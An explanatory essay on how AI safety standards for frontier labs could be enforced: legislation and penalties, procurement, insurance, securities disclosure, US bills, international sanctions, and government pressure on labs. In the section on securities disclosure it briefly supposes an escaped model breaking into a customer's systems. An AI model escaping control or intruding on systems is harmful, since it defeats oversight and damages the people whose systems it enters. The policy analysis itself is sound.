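Critics suspect the labs' motives. *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (Godoy, 2026) quotes Andrew Ferguson, the head of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), as saying "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies seek both regulation and an exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed an exemption but saw value in official guidance. The Just Security article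 was written by supporters of the bill who helped to shape it.

The critics have a good case against a broad antitrust exemption, and common reporting forms and test methods probably don't need one. Penalties and joint pauses are harder for labs to arrange privately. Felstead points out that the antitrust problem would largely disappear if a statute specified when labs must stop, because they would then be complying with the law rather than acting on an agreement with each other.

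### How voluntary rules gain force

A legislature can make a promise legally binding, as California did in SB 53 with the safety frameworks that companies had promised at Seoul. The law also lets the state penalise a lab that breaks its own framework. Labs therefore have more reason to follow their frameworks, but also a reason to write them vaguely.

Governments could use purchasing rules to enforce the standards without creating a new regulator. The Pentagon already requires contractors that handle certain sensitive information to meet cybersecurity standards written by NIST. Agencies could similarly buy AI only from labs that used a common incident form and allowed outside review. The largest American labs want government business, but the condition would have no effect on developers that don't.

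Insurers could charge a lab more if it had no independent audit, much as the nuclear utilities' insurer considers plant ratings when setting premiums. To set fair prices, insurers need a history of losses, which shared standards for incident reporting would help supply. Insurance would be less useful against catastrophes, because the damage could exceed both what any policy covers and what the company could pay.

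Securities law already requires some disclosure. Companies listed in the US must report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material, meaning important to investors. A break-in to a customer's systems by an escaped model might qualify. A near miss with no financial effect probably wouldn't, even if it revealed a serious danger.

Finally, a company can be liable for false statements. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as deception, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion for breaking an earlier privacy settlement with the agency. *The FTC Has Launched a Major Investigation Into Top AI Firms* (Bolt, 2026) reports that the FTC began investigating leading AI firms in September. Such liability suits transparency reports because it doesn't require agreement on how safe a model should be. But a lab can reduce its exposure by promising less, so this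 liability works best alongside a law that specifies what every lab must disclose.

### Penalties in current laws and new bills

| Law | Maximum penalty | Enforcement by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | The attorney general has announced an investigation of the Hugging Face breach |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Takes effect in January 2027 |
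| EU AI Act, for general-purpose models | €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher | The AI Office is preparing its first cases |

For a company with €20 billion in turnover, the maximum European fine is €600 million, hundreds of times the Californian maximum. If releasing a model a month early were worth $50 million to a lab, a $1 million fine would not deter it even if detection were certain. The American penalties are better suited to getting labs to file their reports, because filing costs little. Investigations can also hurt a lab's reputation and produce evidence for private lawsuits.

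The federal government has acted against a lab without any AI safety statute. According to Just Security, officials worried about the capabilities of two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, and imposed export controls on them for 18 days. The controls were a much stronger measure than a small fine, but they weren't based on a published safety standard that other labs could follow.

Congress had three major proposals before it in early December, none of them yet law. Transformer, a publication on AI policy, compares them in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up model evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. They differ in what else they would do:

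- The FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, would set no binding federal safety standards.
- The MONITOR Act, from Senator Adam Schiff, would require approval before a developer released an advanced model.
- The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, would put government evaluators inside labs and make developers liable when their models harmed third parties through unintended actions. It would also let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

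The SAFE AI Act comes closest to backing the labs' standards with a public authority that can inspect the companies and punish them, as the SEC does for FINRA. But most of the Act's measures would take 18 months to start, and several generations of models could appear in that time.

### The case for waiting

Opponents of binding rules argue that legislators will write them for models that soon become obsolete. One of the Chamber of Commerce's contributors made this point about an antitrust exemption, adding that agencies can amend guidance more easily than Congress can amend a statute. The objection is strong against laws that name particular tests or computing thresholds, but weaker against a duty to report incidents, because that duty can stay the same while an agency updates the details.

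Rules can also protect large companies from smaller competitors, as Ferguson and critics of FINRA warn. Legislators can exempt smaller firms from some rules, as SB 53 does with its fuller requirements, but a small developer can still release a dangerous model. It makes more sense to exempt small developers from expensive audits than from reporting serious incidents.

The argument that rules would shrink the American lead over China depends on how much time a rule takes. Meserole told Congress that the lead had fallen from 12–18 months to 4–6 months. A two-page incident report would hardly affect it, but a compulsory 90-day review before release would equal half to three-quarters of it. However, labs could keep developing models during the review, and Chinese companies can't distil a model without access to it. Just Security suggests that limiting early access might therefore help to preserve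 the lead.

The case for waiting thus applies more strongly to approval systems and limits on development than to reporting and review standards. Waiting also has a drawback. Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that a framework with voluntary compliance produces only "a suggestion, not a standard".

### Sanctions between states

If either the US or China broke a limit on training, the other could stop observing it too. This is the simplest sanction because it needs no court and no third country's help. But it destroys what both sides wanted from the agreement, and it comes too late if the violator has already gained a decisive lead. A smaller step, such as suspending the exchange of confidential reports, would preserve more of the agreement.

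Trade restrictions can add to the penalties for violations. The United States already keeps the best AI chips from China, so it has less left to threaten. It could relax some controls as part of a deal and restore them after a violation, though chips that China had bought in the meantime would keep working. China can restrict exports of rare-earth metals, which manufacturers need for many kinds of electronics. When it tightened those controls in 2025, the two governments soon negotiated a truce. Each government can therefore hurt the other quickly but has to expect retaliation.

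Publicly naming violators is the easiest way to put pressure on them. It can be powerful when it changes how others do business. The G7 set up the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to write standards against money laundering. The task force is not based on a treaty, but Brookings notes that a country that doesn't comply can be put on a financial blacklist. An AI equivalent might make data centre investors avoid a country that refused inspections. It would be less effective against a great power. The task force, for example, suspended Russia's membership in 2023 after the invasion of Ukraine but did not blacklist it. An accuser also has to show its evidence, which may mean revealing how its spies obtained it.

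All these sanctions take time:

response time = time to detect + time to agree on a penalty + time for the penalty to hurt

Felstead cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete doubles roughly every four months. If a cheating state kept up that pace while everyone else stood still, its lead would grow as follows:

| Response time | Length of tasks, compared with the limit |
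|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 times |
| 4 months | 2 times |
| 12 months | 8 times |

A secret project would probably advance more slowly, but ordinary trade disputes take far longer than a year. The US complained to the World Trade Organization about European subsidies to Airbus in 2004 and did not win permission to retaliate until 2019. In the earlier inequality, such a delay increases the gain from cheating before the penalty arrives.

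Governments can save time by agreeing on the penalty beforehand. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, a participant could restore UN sanctions in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so no ally of Iran could veto their return. Britain, France and Germany started this process in August 2025, and the sanctions came back a month later. An AI agreement could restore chip controls in the same way. Monitors will sometimes raise false alarms, so the automatic penalties should be easy to reverse, such as a temporary halt to chip deliveries.

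### When a government tells a lab to ignore the rules

A lab may find it harder to resist pressure from its own government than from a competitor. In February 2026 the Pentagon pressed Anthropic to drop terms barring the use of its models for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused. The administration told federal agencies to stop using its products and labelled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within a day.

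Anthropic kept its rule despite the consequences, but the government could turn to another supplier. That would be harder if every lab shared the same standard. However, competitors that agreed not to sell a service to the Pentagon could face antitrust claims, as with any boycott. Governments could use their purchasing to enforce a safety standard, but they can also use it to pressure labs into abandoning one.

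Chinese companies are less able than American ones to refuse government demands. A 2017 law requires organisations to support the state's intelligence work and keep it secret, and companies can't expect an independent court to protect them. American officials can also enforce silence, for example by classifying a project.

A shared standard could make such interference easier to notice. Each report could include a statement that no government had ordered the lab to leave anything out. If the statement disappeared, readers would know something had changed, even if the lab could not explain what. Some technology companies have used similar statements to hint at secret demands for customer data. A government could still force a lab to keep publishing the statement after it had become false.

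Reporting to more than one government offers some further protection. An American lab that has signed the EU's Code must report serious incidents to the AI Office even if the US government objects. If the lab hid an incident on US government orders, it would risk an EU fine and might need to involve more of its staff in the deception. But the Code allows redactions that national security law requires, so a determined government could still keep the facts from the AI Office. The Chinese government receives no such reports and would have to rely on its own intelligence.
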